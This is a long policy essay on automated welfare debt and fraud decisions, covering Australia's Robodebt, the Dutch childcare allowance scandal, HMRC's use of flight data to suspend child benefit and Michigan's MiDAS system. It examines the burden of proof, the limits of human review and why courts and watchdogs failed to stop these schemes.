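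Amato's case never reached a contested hearing, because the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully. Her lawyers reported in Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) that the Federal Court made orders on 27 November 2019 that both sides had agreed to. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, Justice Davies' order stated that "There was no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. Probative material is evidence that tends to prove a point. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful.

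A debt exists only if a person received more benefit than the law allowed. The amount allowed depended on her income in each fortnight, so without evidence about those fortnights there was no lawful debt. A yearly total is evidence of fortnightly income only if something else indicates that she earned at a steady rate, and her failure to reply to a letter doesn't indicate that. Carney identifies the same errors: the department used average income in place of actual income, reversed the onus of proof and failed to apply the correct standard of proof.

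In June 2021 Murphy declared debts in the class action invalid where the department had relied solely on tax office data and had no evidence that the person probably earned a constant fortnightly income. An average could still be good evidence if a claimant had a fixed salary all year and an employment contract to show it. But the department had used averages without such evidence, and recovered about A$751 million from the people affected.

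The Amato orders applied a requirement that already existed when Robodebt began. Tribunal members had applied it to individual debts before then, but the department did not change how it treated everyone else. A rule that the agency must prove its case is therefore necessary, but someone also has to enforce it.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch law openly placed the burden of proof on parents. The tax authority paid childcare allowance in advance, based on parents' estimates, and calculated the final amount after the year ended. Parents had to be able to show their childcare contract, the hours and costs, and that they had paid their own share. If any of this evidence was missing, the parent bore the consequences, even if the cause was a childcare agency's poor record-keeping.

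The Dutch tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full contribution had no right to any allowance for that year, and until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the state pays a €9,000 allowance and the parent owes €1,000, but she can prove payments of only €900. She would have to repay the full €9,000. Under a proportional rule, she would keep 99% of the allowance because she had shown 99% of the costs, and would repay €90, a hundredth as much.

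In Robodebt, the department's inference about a person's income was often false, whereas a Dutch official could demand €9,000 after correctly finding that €100 was unpaid. Moving the burden of proof to the tax authority would have helped parents whose documents had gone missing, but not those who had underpaid slightly. They needed a rule that the authority could reclaim only the part of the allowance that the error affected.

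### Child benefit and flight records in Britain

In 2025, two years after the royal commission reported on Robodebt, Britain's tax authority suspended the child benefit of thousands of families and told them to prove that they still lived in the country. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays the benefit to around 6.9 million families, who generally have to be UK residents. HMRC had good reason to worry about people who moved abroad without telling it. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the government's independent auditor, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

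The method worked fairly well in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first checked HMRC's own payroll system for signs that a person was still employed in the UK, and removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of those claimants ineligible.

The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout, which began in August 2025. HMRC brought in temporary staff, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries. In each case it stopped payments immediately and gave the claimant a month to provide evidence of residence, including return tickets, a letter from a school, bank statements and a summary from a family doctor. Claimants who had flown to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. In an earlier assessment,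 HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families.

The passenger data was known to include people who booked a flight but never took it, and to miss anyone who came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. The search period had also grown from one year to five, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The longer period made it more likely that an enquiry would concern a child born after the parent's supposed absence.

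As in Australia, the agency had access to evidence that could have cleared many of these people. When it ran a simplified payroll check in October and November, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. HMRC told the auditors that its staff had made the suspension decisions without automated decision-making. If so, this problem can arise even when people make the final decision.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the latest official figures in a letter to parliament. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. Earlier counts looked worse for HMRC because eligible claimants cleared their names faster than HMRC closed the other cases. In January, Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported that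 almost three-quarters of those affected had their payments back. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* counts over 8,000 eligible people suspended without warning, fewer than the 14,400 in Marks's letter. The difference is probably the people whom the payroll check cleared, about 22% of all cases.

Even the final figures do not show exactly who lived in the UK. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, so the 9,300 presumably include some residents who never received the letter or found the form too daunting. Some non-residents may also have been counted as eligible, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the auditors thought had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

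Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier in November 2025. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which announces a separate inquiry, reports that the Treasury Committee found HMRC had removed the employment checks when it expanded the use of flight data. One MP complained that families had been "forced to prove their innocence", according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*.

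HMRC changed course much faster than the Australian department, within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records first and given people a month to respond before stopping payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible. These results are encouraging, but early results can shift considerably, as the 2025 figures did.

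### A duty to answer and a duty to disprove

The best argument for putting some of the burden on claimants is that they know things the authority does not. A family can claim child benefit for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the parents emigrate in that time, HMRC does not know. An Australian student likewise knows where she worked. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on it. The obvious alternative to targeted enquiries is to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly. If claimants could ignore reasonable questions, dishonest people would benefit most.

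All this justifies a duty to answer questions. A claimant should say truthfully what she knows and hand over the documents she has. A duty to disprove an inference goes much further, because she has to pay unless she can show that the agency's guess is wrong, even if she has no way to do so. If the department's letter had reached Amato, a duty to answer would have required her to confirm that she worked at the café and say roughly when she earned the money. The department could then have asked the café for the payroll.

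An agency's purpose determines what it may conclude from silence. An agency deciding whether to continue a benefit can reasonably stop paying someone who ignores repeated questions, provided it has good reason to believe she received them and restores the money if she later proves eligible. But silence about a past payment shows very little. A court may sometimes hold withheld evidence against a person, but only if she had the evidence and knew that someone wanted it, and Amato may not have known because she had moved house.

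Under this approach, the agency will fail to recover some real debts. If the café had closed and its records were gone, the second and third people in the table would keep money they owed. Under the opposite rule, the first person would pay A$5,850 that she did not owe. The agency is the better party to bear the loss because it can compel others to produce evidence, it can spread its losses over all taxpayers, and it decides how many years to wait before checking. Murphy similarly describes the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and the people it pursued.

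If the agency had to prove each debt, it would in practice need evidence of income for every fortnight in dispute, or evidence that the person's pay was steady, before sending a demand. If getting that evidence would cost more than the debt is worth, the agency should usually drop the debt. Under Robodebt, the government pursued amounts as small as A$50, which makes sense only if claimants do the checking.

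### Pausing recovery and limiting old debts

The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, adopt a full debt recovery policy (Recommendation 18.1). Staff would have to consider each person's circumstances, and they could not start or continue recovery while a debt was under review or in dispute unless the law expressly allowed it. People would get ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency referred it for recovery. A government could weaken the pause on recovery by legislating such an exception.

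Such a pause helps only people who know about their debt. Amato could not dispute hers in time because she learned of it four months after the government took her refund. The agency would also need to confirm that it had reached people before taking their money, for example by using an address or phone number from a recent tax return.

Recommendation 18.1, as written, also would not cover a case like Britain's, where the agency stopped a current benefit instead of collecting an old debt. Claimants there needed payments to continue during the enquiry, which would have been fairly cheap. At 2026–27 rates, one more month of child benefit for all 9,300 people whom HMRC found ineligible would have cost £1–2 million, depending on the number of children, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. By comparison, HMRC put its savings from the first rollout at £60 million.

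Legislation passed in 2016 abolished Australia's six-year limit on bringing proceedings to recover these debts. Recommendation 18.2 would restore it, and the commission saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. A limit gives the agency a reason to check debts while payslips and payroll records still exist. But six years is a long time to keep payslips, and many Robodebt cases would have fallen within the limit. If the six years had started when Amato received her money in June 2012, her debt would have been within the limit when the department raised it and slightly past it when the department took her tax refund. The department needed no court proceedings to take that refund, so a limit should explicitly cover such seizures too.

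### Access to the evidence behind a decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people who want to challenge an algorithmic decision need evidence more than an explanation. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation, but she can't check whether the score is right. Stewart calls the missing protection "evidentiary rights".

The study covers 168 legal cases from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, on matters including jobs, credit, healthcare and government benefits. Stewart found them through legal databases, regulators' announcements, academic surveys and journalism. For each case, Stewart recorded whether the people challenging the decision had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system, and whether they succeeded. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

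In the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 out of 109, or 93%, while those without access won one out of 11. That one win involved mass lockouts at California's unemployment agency in 2021, which ended because of public and political pressure. Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, success rates were between 92% and 94% whether they had received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. In four cases, challengers received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence, and they lost all four.

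These percentages don't show how much access would help a typical claimant, because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges such selection effects and presents the result as a diagnosis of where challenges fail, without claiming that access causes success. The numbers are also small and slightly inconsistent, with 11 finished cases without access in one table and 13 in another. One person did all the coding, and a borderline case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Such challengers are more likely to win anyway, so this rule could produce part of the pattern.

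Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation" as a remedy. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could then change the inputs up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. If an applicant's score jumped when she altered only her graduation year, she would have grounds for an appeal. For fraud detection systems, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives, to make it harder for people to learn how to cheat.

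This would suit a learned model whose output changes with inputs that should not affect it. Robodebt had the opposite fault, because its output did not change with the timing of earnings, which mattered. If a claimant had earned all her income in the first half of the year instead of the second, the debt calculated from her average income would have been the same. Stewart's proposed grounds for appeal all depend on a change in the output, so this test would have given her none. The right would also need to cover results that stay the same when they should change.

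Seeing the calculation may not be enough either. After Amato called the department in February 2019, an officer rechecked her debt, found that it had used the wrong starting date and reduced it to A$2,504.42, still using the average. The department sent her a schedule of the calculations in March, and in April she agreed to a payment plan. She did not yet have the café's payroll records, which the department could have demanded and shared with her before it asked for any money.

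## What was lost with human review, and does restoring it work?

Officials handled Deanna Amato's debt twice before she sued, once to raise it and once to recheck it, but nobody asked the café for her payroll records either time. An official can evidently take part in a decision without usefully reviewing it, so a promise to put people back into an automated process needs some scrutiny.

### What compliance officers used to do

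Before 2015, an Australian compliance officer who found a gap between tax and benefit records would question the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From payroll records, she could see which fortnights the person had worked. If a student seemed to have earned exactly the same amount in term time and over the summer, she could ask why. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers averaged incomes relatively seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting that the average was about right.

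The department had evidence that this work mattered before cabinet approved the scheme. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed. That figure includes small differences, so it does not show how much the method would overcharge people.

Officers also had to decide what to do when recipients did not reply. In the manual pilot of May and June 2015, about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget plans. Staff in the pilot used the tax office figure when this happened, so a method that the department called a last resort could apply to more than half of all cases.

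An officer on the phone may notice that someone is ill, grieving or unable to cope with a form. An automated process can allow for this only if somebody has recorded it. The department recorded it with a "vulnerability indicator", a marker on the person's file. In September 2015 the department learned that one recipient had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. He later died by suicide. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that his file should have carried the marker, and that the department's internal investigation of his case should have noticed this. It recommended that these markers never expire automatically and that staff speak to the person before removing one. It also called for more social workers and more face-to-face help.

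The commission found that the loss of the human element was a key factor in the harm, and noted that the coded rules would stay in place until a person changed them, iTnews reports. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, took the report's key message to be that there should have been a "human in the loop", a person who can step in before an automated decision takes effect.

The government had already restored a human check in February 2017, when it added a manual step before the department could raise an averaged debt. The commission accepted that the minister, Alan Tudge, partly wanted to make the system work better, but found that he also wanted to repair the scheme's public image and that he did not change averaging or the reversed burden of proof. The department raised Amato's debt under this revised procedure.

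### Staff who raised the alarm

Officers who handle files every day also learn things their managers don't know. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned in 2015 that the new process could not produce the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her director and assistant director. In January 2017 the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to Campbell the same day. The commission found that the assurance was false and that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns or those of a whistleblower.

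Others besides Taylor had concerns. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing it. Macdonald adds that other public servants felt silenced when they spoke up, and that some left the public service. The Canberra Times also reports that several told the commission nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

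Taylor's complaint was specific enough that her managers could have tested it by pulling a few dozen files and ringing the employers. That matters because staff no doubt also complain about schemes that work well, and an inquiry held afterwards naturally finds the people who turned out to be right. The commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programs, a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback, and time in frontline roles for senior executives. The duty to respond is probably the most useful, because Taylor was already able to raise her concerns.

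### How Michigan automated findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined tens of thousands of old fraud findings and counted separately those that a computer had made alone. Its review comes closer than Robodebt does to a clean comparison between cases that officials had examined and cases that they had not.

The agency's system, MiDAS, applied "logic trees", which are branching rules that the agency wrote in advance. A federal judge described the process in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit brought by five claimants. It worked roughly like this:

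1. The program compared a claimant's records with her employer's and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It sent her a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply if she had chosen electronic correspondence, or 14 days on paper.
3. If she missed the deadline, the program recorded by default that she had intentionally misled the agency.
4. If she replied, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said that she had not meant to give false information.
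5. The program sent notices demanding the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
6. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment. If she still did not pay, the agency could take her tax refund and then part of her wages.

MiDAS could not distinguish an intentional falsehood from a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she said she never saw. She did not reply, and on that basis the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded US$7,095 plus a penalty of four times that amount. Cahoo was partly to blame, since she admitted deleting the agency's emails, but that is poor evidence that she lied to get benefits.

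### What Michigan found when it looked again

The often quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The system had flagged 53,633 cases in all, so the review covered fewer than half.

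The agency then reviewed every unappealed case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which are a better guide.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
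| The computer flagged the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 fraud findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

In most of the cases where the agency reversed its finding, it concluded that it had overpaid the person but that she had not intended fraud. The reversal still mattered a great deal to her, because the penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. An earlier audit by the state's Auditor General had found a similar pattern in appeals. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of appeals against findings of misrepresentation, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases are more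 likely to appeal, so this figure is weaker evidence about those who did not.

The investigators' real effect on the error rate could have been much larger than the rough halving in the table, or nothing at all, because the review left out cases in which an investigator found no fraud and there was therefore no penalty. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags were unfounded in both groups, and that investigators dropped 73 of those 85 and none of the 15 sound ones. They would have caught about 86% of the errors, yet 12 of their 27 fraud findings, or 44%, would still have been wrong.

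But the two groups may have differed from the start. If the cases sent to investigators were stronger, the 44% could have come about even if the investigators caught no errors. In its announcement, the agency did not report how many flags the investigators dropped, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, nearly half of the accusations that investigators let through were overturned on a second review.

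### What the investigators missed

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to interim figures in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved the same mistake, but averaged income over a longer period. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, had supposedly earned exactly US$733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

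All other reasons together account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases re-examined. Most of the known errors in this group therefore came from a rule that staff applied as instructed. Some of the reversed findings may have been correct, because the agency now reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not.

Another 15% of the reversals came from new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) had described this group of cases as already involving "contact with the claimant". In some cases, that contact may have been little more than a questionnaire.

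The court documents show that staff had little discretion. Employees could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the program, which counted a missed deadline as fraud no matter who applied them. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where, as she recalled, she no longer lived. She gave the agency a new address that December, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. Two and a half weeks later, the agency issued another finding of fraud, which she eventually got overturned.

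Before MiDAS was ready, the consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on the claimant. That reluctance was one of the few protections claimants had. CSG proposed that an examiner review the system's recommendations. But examiners would need a manager's approval only to disagree with the system, which would encourage busy examiners to agree.

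Staff helped end the practice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud trees but his advice went "unheeded". These accounts come from pre-trial rulings. In 2023 an appeals court gave Geskey and the director immunity, because no clearly established law forbade the procedures as the remaining plaintiffs had experienced them (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). A separate class action settled for US$20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

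Since August 2015, trained staff have decided all fraud cases in Michigan and contacted the claimant or employer when they need more information. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a legal settlement that made these practices binding. Together with the end of averaging, these changes are a much better remedy than having staff sign off on the computer's findings.

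### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

Many governments have written human oversight into their rules for algorithms. The technology-policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart. Green also objects that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency a junior employee to blame when something goes wrong. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

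Experiments with officials have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite warning signs. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers after seeing a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other information contradicted. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

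The second study also tested whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from a computer or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third study, which repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants might have differed from the earlier participants anyway, and nobody knows whether such alertness lasts.

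These results do not show that officials are good at catching errors. Someone who trusts an algorithm as much as they trust an expert may be trusting both too much. Reviewers who override a system mainly when its answer surprises them can also add a bias that the system did not have.

A larger European study supports this. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, published in 2025 by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The two groups followed their recommendations about equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Participants in studies like these don't deal with claimants or face pressure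 from managers to finish cases. Contact with claimants might make officials more careful, but a backlog probably makes them less careful.

### Conditions for a real review

Regulators have begun to say what human review must include. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published draft guidance on "meaningful human involvement" on 31 March 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the computer's output, and be able to challenge or override it. If the reviewer only rubber-stamps a decision, it is still legally solely automated, and the person affected is entitled to extra safeguards.

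Michigan's logic trees would have failed this test, because an employee who followed them could not reach a different result. The officer who raised Amato's debt would probably have failed it too, since officers following the procedure had to treat the average as accurate enough. The test is a good start, but it mostly covers what a reviewer can do, and whether she does it depends on several other things.

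An officer reviewing a debt needs information that the computer did not use. If she sees just a yearly total and the calculated debt, she can check only the division. In Britain's child benefit pilot, payroll records gave staff such information.

Most of the cost of human review is staff time. Suppose a proper review takes two hours. Australia would have needed about 25 full-time officers at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, and more than 1,100 at 20,000 a week. If each review took five minutes, about 50 people could handle the same weekly load, and the agency could still tell parliament that an official had looked at every case. An agency that promises human review should therefore publish how many minutes it allows for each file.

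Officers need authority that extends beyond the single case. An officer who sees that averaging has produced a false debt can correct that debt, but other officers will keep meeting the same error. Taylor needed a way to get the rule suspended while somebody checked it. Agencies could automatically pause a rule after a certain number of similar objections from staff, although managers would have to guard against objections to rules that staff merely dislike.

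Bad incentives can undo the benefits of human review. Agreeing with the computer should take as much paperwork as disagreeing with it, and managers should not judge staff by the number of debts they raise. An agency should not profit from its own accusations. Michigan's unemployment penalties went into a state fund that grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and the legislature used US$10 million of it to help balance the budget. Nobody has shown that this money influenced individual findings, but it gave the state little reason to correct errors quickly.

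Finally, the agency has to record how often reviewers change the result, and it has to interpret that number carefully. Let *e* be the share of the system's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Then:

decisions changed = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

wrong decisions left = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

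The table gives three invented examples in which reviewers never spoil a correct result, so that *f* is zero.

| System's results that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Decisions changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 5% |

In the first two rows, reviewers change 5% of decisions, but one agency has no errors left and the other is wrong almost half the time. To find out which situation it is in, an agency could have a separate team decide a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the computer's answer, and count the differences. It could also slip in test files with known errors, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. An agency whose reviewers change almost no decisions should be worried unless a check like this has shown that the system is almost always right.

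### Australia's aged care and disability tools

In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre" of human services. Critics say its newer systems do the opposite. In aged care, an automated tool helps set how much support an older person gets at home. *No more Robodebt*, in The Medical Republic, reports a speech by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, who says that for most of a year the tool's result was final and staff could not override it even if they believed it was wrong. She says people with decades of experience consider some of the results clearly wrong, and that older Australians have lost support while their health was declining. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing, an advocacy group, also says the algorithm decides funding without human oversight.

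The government is also introducing automated tools in the National Disability Insurance Scheme to determine who is eligible and then how much support they get. Chaney (2026) wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that the new aged care and disability tools left people little capacity to override them.

After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government conceded a limited fix for aged care results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney objects that it came very late and does nothing for disability support or other benefits. She has introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and a fast right of review.

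Most of this account comes from the tool's critics, and their examples don't show how often it is wrong. However often that is, the wording of the fix is a problem because it requires assessors to find the tool's answer clearly incorrect. An assessor who has visited a woman at home may be fairly sure that she needs more help than the tool allows, but not sure enough to meet that standard. The tool's answer therefore stands in every close case. This also reverses the burden of proof, though here the assessor, rather than the claimant, has to disprove the result.

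If assessors can freely override the tool's results, two people with the same needs may get different packages because one had a more generous assessor or a more persistent family. That is a legitimate reason to limit overrides, but the government could instead allow them, require a short written reason for each, and compare assessors with one another. The written reasons would also show where the tool goes wrong.

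### The case for automation

Human review doesn't guarantee correct decisions. Dutch officials checked parents' files by hand and still treated whole families as fraudsters over small errors. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified 41% of the unemployment decisions they heard on appeal in the year to September 2016. For most of that year, the computer no longer decided fraud cases. The figure covers every kind of dispute, and people often bring new facts to a hearing, but it is hardly evidence that officials decide correctly without the computer.

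People are also slow, and a late payment can be as harmful as a wrong one when the rent is due. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation, and says it can free up time. Chaney agrees that automation can handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people alone, leaving public servants more time for complicated cases. A program that calculates a payment from verified weekly wages will probably make fewer mistakes than a tired official doing the same calculation.

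An agency can get many of these benefits by automating mainly the decisions that favour claimants. A program could approve a claim, restore a payment or close an enquiry when the records support it, and pass the case to an official whenever the result would cost the claimant money. Britain's tax authority did something like this when it used its payroll check to restore thousands of child benefit payments automatically. Nobody had to spend two hours on each file, and the families did not have to find their bank statements. But an automatic payment made in error can later become a debt, so the agency should check a sample of these approvals within weeks, while people still have their payslips.

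## Why did complaints, courts and watchdogs not stop the schemes?

Robodebt ran for more than four years, although government lawyers, tribunal members and the Commonwealth Ombudsman all looked at whether it was legal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the royal commission reports that the government carried out about 1.15 million income reviews under the scheme. About 930,000 of them, or 81%, date from early 2017 or later. Newspapers had reported the false debts by then, so an effective check at that point would have prevented most of the reviews.

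### Legal advice that never reached cabinet

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law and policy behind it. In December 2014, in-house lawyers advised that officials had to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight, and that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the head of Australia's main review tribunal, describes this advice. DSS officials at first agreed that the plan would need a change in the law. But when a cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March 2015, the submission mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle.

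According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two DSS officials on 27 February that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the draft submission and added a statement that the plan would not change how the department assessed income.

This deception explains only part of the failure. The anti-corruption commission concluded that by 25 March the same two officials knew the plan still relied on averaging. They had come to accept Human Services' argument that the plan needed no new law because compliance officers had long averaged incomes as a last resort. Nobody put that argument to an independent lawyer. The commission thought that with competent independent advice, cabinet would very likely have approved the plan only with a change in the law, if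 at all.

The gap was hard for ministers to notice because the plan was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio's budget submission, and the committee worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. The royal commission has since recommended that such proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that these rules were in place.

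In 2017, DSS obtained a more favourable legal opinion, which the royal commission found was wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft advice that the law did not allow debts based on this kind of averaging. DSS never had the advice finalised, so officials could treat it as not final. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave similar advice in September 2019.

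The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that both departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reports guidance forbidding officials to leave advice in draft because it is unwelcome. A department can still avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it, or by describing its plan to the lawyers so narrowly that they raise no objection.

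### 431 rulings that the public could not read

A person who disputed a Robodebt could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal offered merits review, meaning it could reconsider the whole decision and replace it with a better one. At the first of two tiers, a tribunal member heard the claimant in private, usually without the department, and did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published the result.

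Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the use of averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou. The department did not take any of its losses on averaging to the second tier.

Terry Carney, the legal scholar, made one of these decisions in March 2017, when he was a tribunal member. He ordered the department to make submissions on specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, answer two of his questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling. The department's duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

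The two-tier system let the department avoid public scrutiny by not appealing. When it lost at the first tier, it gave up one debt and nobody outside the case learned why. If it appealed and lost again, the reasons would be public. The earlier estimates of 794,000 debts and A$1.73 billion give an average debt of about A$2,200, so losing 431 of them cost the department roughly A$1 million. A public defeat would have put the whole A$1.73 billion at risk. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 an adviser who recommended against appealing warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

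The rulings were not widely known inside the department either. Its secretary was legally required to consider relevant tribunal decisions, but the royal commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones. The senior official who ran internal reviews admitted that they had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

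First-tier decisions did not bind other tribunal members, and about one in five of those that took a position accepted averaging. The department could reasonably hesitate to rewrite a national scheme on that basis, but the disagreement was also a reason to get an authoritative answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court.

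Claimants could go to court, but few could afford it, and the department could end a case by cancelling the debt. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case succeeded later that year because her lawyers continued it after the department had returned her money.

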